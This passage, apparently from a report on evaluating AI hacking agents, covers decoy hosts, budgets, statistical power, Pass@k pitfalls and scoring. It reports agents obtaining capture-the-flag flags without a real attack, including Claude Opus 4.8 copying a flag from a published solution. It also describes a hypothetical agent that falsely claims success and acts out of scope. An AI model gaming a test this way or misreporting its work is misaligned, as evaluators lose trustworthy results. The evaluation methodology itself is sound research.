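The fixed total budget shows how much harmless hosts hinder an attacker who can't spend more as the network grows. The fixed budget per host lets the agent examine every host as closely as it could on the smallest network, so a lower score on a larger network is unlikely to come from a lack of money.

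The second rule needs an extra control. An agent that immediately dismissed all 27 harmless hosts would have almost $150 left for the three vulnerable ones, so it might do better than it did with $15. The researchers should also run the network without harmless hosts at $30, $75 and $150, and compare networks only at the same total budget. Limits on steps, tokens and time have to follow the same rule as the money, or the agent may run out of one while it has plenty of another.

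The agent shouldn't know how many hosts are vulnerable. Addresses should change from run to run, so that no agent does well just because a vulnerable host comes first in its scan. A few networks should have no vulnerable hosts, to test whether the agent can tell when to give up. On the other networks, the vulnerable hosts should be moderately difficult to exploit, because if an agent captures no flags on the smallest network, adding harmless hosts can't lower its score.

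### What each pattern would mean

The table compares the largest network with the one that has no harmless hosts, at the same total budget each time:

| Change in score at $15 | Change in score at $150 | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Little | Little | The agent leaves harmless hosts alone or drops them quickly |
| Large fall | Little | Harmless hosts use up the budget |
| Large fall | Large fall | The agent overlooks hosts, loses track of its work or stops too early |
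| Little | Large fall | Longer runs cause trouble, perhaps by exceeding what the model can read at once |

False leads probably explain the second pattern. Screening 27 extra hosts at the price assumed earlier costs about 7 cents, which would hardly matter to an agent with $15.

The third pattern calls for a follow-up test in which the researchers tell the agent which hosts are vulnerable. If its score recovers, the agent was bad at choosing targets. If the score stays low, the agent probably has trouble working on a large network even when it knows which hosts to target.

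The versions with 3 and 12 harmless hosts help separate these causes. False leads should lower the score gradually as the network grows, but a limit on how much text the model can read may cause a sudden drop once the scan results no longer fit.

The first pattern is the easiest to misread, because an agent will also ignore harmless hosts that are obviously harmless.

### Harmless hosts that look vulnerable

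A harmless host tests judgement only if the agent has some reason to suspect it. A good choice is a host that runs the same product as a vulnerable one, with the flaw fixed and similar pages, accounts and data. If every harmless host ran WordPress and no vulnerable one did, an agent could score well by skipping WordPress.

Putting the fixed copy in the same network as the vulnerable original could make the test easier, because the agent could compare the two and notice what had changed. Researchers can avoid this by putting them in separate networks.

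A supposedly harmless host may also have a weakness that nobody intended. *AgentCyberRange* reports that agents found vulnerabilities that were not on the benchmark's list, including previously unknown ones in popular software. In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) counted 20 vulnerabilities in a practice target whose usual test checks only whether the agent obtains one flag. If an agent broke into a "harmless" host through such a weakness, the test would record a false lead even though the agent had chosen a vulnerable machine.

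Before the experiment, human experts and a strong agent should attack each harmless host separately, with a generous budget. A secret string on the host would prove any break-in, both then and during the test. If someone later finds a weakness, the researchers should reclassify the host and rescore the earlier runs. They should also repeat the check periodically, because a host that was fully patched in June may have a publicly known flaw by September.

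### Two agents with two flags each

Suppose two agents each run once on the version with 12 harmless hosts and a total budget of $15. The instructions also name one machine outside the scope. Both agents capture two flags, but other measures show large differences:

| Measure | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Flags captured | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Hosts found | 15 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Attempts aimed at vulnerable hosts | 8 of 10 | 8 of 40 |
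| Budget spent on harmless hosts | $2 | $10 |
| Time to first correct target | 6 minutes | 50 minutes |
| False claims of success | 0 | 2 |
| Out-of-scope actions | 0 | 1 |

Agent X attacked all three vulnerable hosts but failed to break into one of them. Agent Y never found the third. X would therefore gain most from better hacking skills, and Y from better search skills.

The percentage of an agent's attempts that go to vulnerable hosts is hard to interpret without knowing what random choice would give, because it tends to fall as researchers add harmless hosts. Y sent 20% of its attempts to vulnerable hosts, the same as random choice would have given, since two of the ten hosts it found were vulnerable. X sent 80% of its attempts to vulnerable hosts on a network where random choice would also have given 20%.

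On the network with 27 harmless hosts, X would probably still capture two flags for $15. Y would probably run out of money, since it had already spent two-thirds of its budget on harmless hosts. Y's 32 attempts on those hosts would also give a defender many more chances to notice it.

A test like this needs more than one measure. For example, an agent that made a single attempt, on the most obviously vulnerable host, would make no attempts on harmless hosts but would miss two flags.

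Researchers have to decide in advance what counts as an attempt. A reasonable definition includes any action that tries to use a weakness and excludes ordinary scanning. They should take the counts from network logs, since an agent's own account may be wrong.

### Why Pass@5 hides the effect

Suppose a run succeeds when the agent captures all three flags, and harmless hosts cut the success rate from 50% to 25%. Under Pass@5, the score falls from 97% to 76%:

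1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97 and 1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.76.

The agent has become half as reliable, but its score has dropped by only about a fifth. A stricter measure, pass^k, counts a task as solved only if all k attempts succeed. With five attempts, pass^5 falls from about 3% to 0.1%, and both values are too close to zero to be much use here. The success rate of single runs shows the change most clearly. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) uses this measure on Cybench, averaging three independent runs of each challenge.

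The formula also holds only if every task has the same chance of success. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 programming tasks. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average run. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, its Pass@5 would have been about 88%. It was only 52.9%, because the agent solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. Readers therefore can't calculate the single-run rate from a published Pass@5, so researchers should publish the result of every run.

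### How many runs the experiment needs

Researchers usually want at least 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. *Statistical primer*, a guide to choosing sample sizes, gives a formula for the number of runs needed in each condition. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, it becomes

n = [1.96 √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.842 √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² / (a − b)²,

where a and b are the two success rates and m is their average.

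| Success without harmless hosts | Success with harmless hosts | Runs needed in each condition |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 58 |
| 60% | 40% | 97 |
| 55% | 45% | 392 |

Detecting a 10-point difference takes roughly four times as many runs as detecting a 20-point one. Most of the studies covered so far ran each condition three to ten times, so they could reliably detect only very large effects.

Pass@5 makes the problem worse. To detect the fall from 97% to 76%, researchers would need about 42 groups of five runs in each condition, or 210 runs. They would need only 58 runs per condition if they compared the single-run success rates behind those scores.

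With a budget of $15 per run, 97 runs in each of two conditions cost at most $2,910, which is manageable. With a budget of $150 per run, the same comparison could cost $29,100, so it makes sense to test the smallest and largest networks at $15 first.

Results from 97 runs on one network apply only to that network. Its three flaws may be unusually easy to spot among harmless hosts, and more runs won't correct for that. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing scores question by question and treating related questions as a group. On one reading test, ignoring such groups made the margin of error about a third of its correct size.

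Miller's formula for comparing two models also works for two versions of a network. If both versions have the same run-to-run variance, the number of matched pairs needed for 80% power is

n = 7.85 × (w + 2r/K) / d²,

where w is the variance of the true effect from one pair to another, r is the run-to-run variance, K is the number of runs on each version, and d is the smallest drop worth detecting.

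Suppose the researchers want to detect a drop of 20 points, the true drop varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 15 points, and r is 0.2. With one run on each version, they need 83 pairs and 166 runs. With ten runs on each, they need 13 pairs and 260 runs. With 100 runs on each, they need about six pairs and 1,200 runs. More pairs are therefore better than more runs per pair, though someone has to build and check every network. Thirteen pairs with ten runs on each version looks like a sensible compromise.

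Showing that harmless hosts make no difference is harder still, because a small study can miss a real effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes safeguards that would help. The researchers decide beforehand how small a change must be to count as negligible. They also compare two sets of runs under identical conditions, which should show no difference, and include a change known to matter, such as removing the agent's network scanner. To show that a 50% success rate changes by less than 10 points in either direction, they would need about 430 runs in each condition, even if the true change were zero.

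Rankings of agents need similar caution. *evalci* (2026) re-analysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

### Flags that don't prove an attack

Even a precise success rate can mislead if agents obtain flags without breaking in. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined the records of 1,435 attempts by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 CTF challenges. In each record, they looked for the point where the flag first appeared and checked whether a real attack came before it.

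| How the agent obtained the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It carried out an attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| It worked the flag out by reasoning, which a person confirmed | 115 | 10.9% |
| Neither | 171 | 16.2% |

The counts in the table are calculated from the published shares and the total of 1,056 flags. In 151 of the 171 unsupported cases, the flag was exposed where the agent could read it. Only 17 involved recalling or looking up the answer. In one of these, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach its target, so it found the organisers' published solution online and copied the flag.

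Counting only flags that followed an attack lowered each model's score by about 17 to 23 points and changed the models' ranking. Cybench had the highest share of unsupported flags, at 31%. That is some reason to be careful with high Cybench scores such as Claude Mythos Preview's, although the study didn't include that model.

The categories are not exact. Two AI models labelled the records without seeing the intended solutions, and on a very easy challenge, the intended solution may be to read an exposed file. Security researchers rechecked 92 cases and agreed with 93.5% of the labels for genuine attacks and 86.7% of the labels for flags that appeared without an attack.

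An exposed flag could hide a real effect of adding harmless hosts, because an agent that finds the flag by chance doesn't need to identify the vulnerable host or break into it. A flag should therefore count only if the logs show an attack on that host.

### Memorised flaws

Generating a new flag for each run, as PACEbench does, prevents an agent from reciting a memorized flag, but the agent can still remember how to exploit a published vulnerability.

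Milner and colleagues cite a study called CTFusion, in which agents solved 14.4% of challenges from a reused public set but 6.3% of those in live competitions. Memory of the public challenges may explain part of the gap, though the live challenges may also have been harder.

A matched pair removes some of this problem, because memory helps the agent on both networks. But an agent that remembers a product's flaw may go straight to the vulnerable host, so the test would underestimate how much harmless hosts matter when the flaw is unfamiliar. Researchers could check for this by building some pairs around flaws published after the model's training ended. If harmless hosts lowered scores more in those pairs, memory was probably reducing their effect in the others.

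### Refusals and agent programs

A model that refuses to attack may be no worse at choosing targets than one that agrees. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developer removed practical hacking material from the training data and trained it to refuse harmful hacking requests. A low score from such a model may show that these measures worked, but it is little evidence of how well the model can tell vulnerable hosts from harmless ones.

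Researchers should count refusals separately and report the results twice, once with refusals counted as failures and once with them excluded. Reporting both matters most if agents refuse more often on larger networks. In that case, excluding refusals would hide a real effect of the extra hosts, while counting them as failures would make the agent's judgement look worse than it is.

The agent program also affects scores, as it did with PACEagent and CAI. In Bjarnason and colleagues' coding tests, the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks in one agent program and 34.9% in another. That difference is larger than many plausible effects of harmless hosts. Both tests in a matched pair therefore have to use the same program, and a claim about a model in general needs results from at least two programs.

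### Scoring without a complete answer key

All of these measures need a complete list of weaknesses, which researchers rarely have for realistic targets. Conde and colleagues, most of whom work for the security company Ethiack, propose a way to score agents using an incomplete list.

Experts list the weaknesses they know of. A language model compares each of the agent's reports with the list, and a matching procedure ensures that no weakness counts twice. Experts periodically review reports that match nothing, add any real weaknesses to the list, and rescore earlier runs. The main measures are recall (the share of known weaknesses that the agent reported) and precision (the share of its reports that were correct).

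The researchers tried this on three practice applications with 108 known weaknesses. They tested the security agents Strix and PentAGI with four models each, and the general coding agent Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Code did best overall, with a precision of 81%, but no agent found every weakness in a single run.

Combining the findings from three runs nearly doubled the recall of Strix with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its reports remained fairly precise. PentAGI with the same model accumulated so many false reports that its precision fell markedly. Pass@k would not show this difference because it does not count false reports.

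This scoring would suit a network with harmless hosts, each of which would start with an empty list. But precision covers only what an agent reports. An agent could spend $10 attacking harmless hosts, report nothing about them and still have perfect precision. Conde and colleagues recommend tracking cost and time throughout the run, which would reveal some of that waste. A test of targeting also has to record how much the agent spent on each host.

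Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, released in June 2026, uses real systems with no planted weaknesses, including phones, databases and hosted software with their normal defences in place. Each challenge fixes the agent's starting point, tools, budget and objective, such as reading a protected file, but gives no hint about where to look. The agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden value. The suite also includes some older software with known flaws, which Irregular labels separately.

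Because nobody knows the solution in advance, Irregular estimates each challenge's difficulty from features such as how strong the defences are and how closely others have examined the code. It then checks the estimate against what models achieve. Hidden markers help testers identify partial success. On one phone, for example, they installed an app with a unique name that the web browser should not be able to access. If the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past the browser's limits.

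Irregular reports that models completed some challenges and found previously unknown vulnerabilities, but its announcement gives no scores for individual models. Irregular also warns against comparing a model tested in June with one tested in September, even on the same version of the benchmark, because a vulnerability may have become public in between.

An agent in *FrontierCyber* has to decide which parts of a system to investigate without knowing whether any are vulnerable. As with AISI's Zero Energy range, this makes the test more realistic but also makes the agent's judgement harder to measure.
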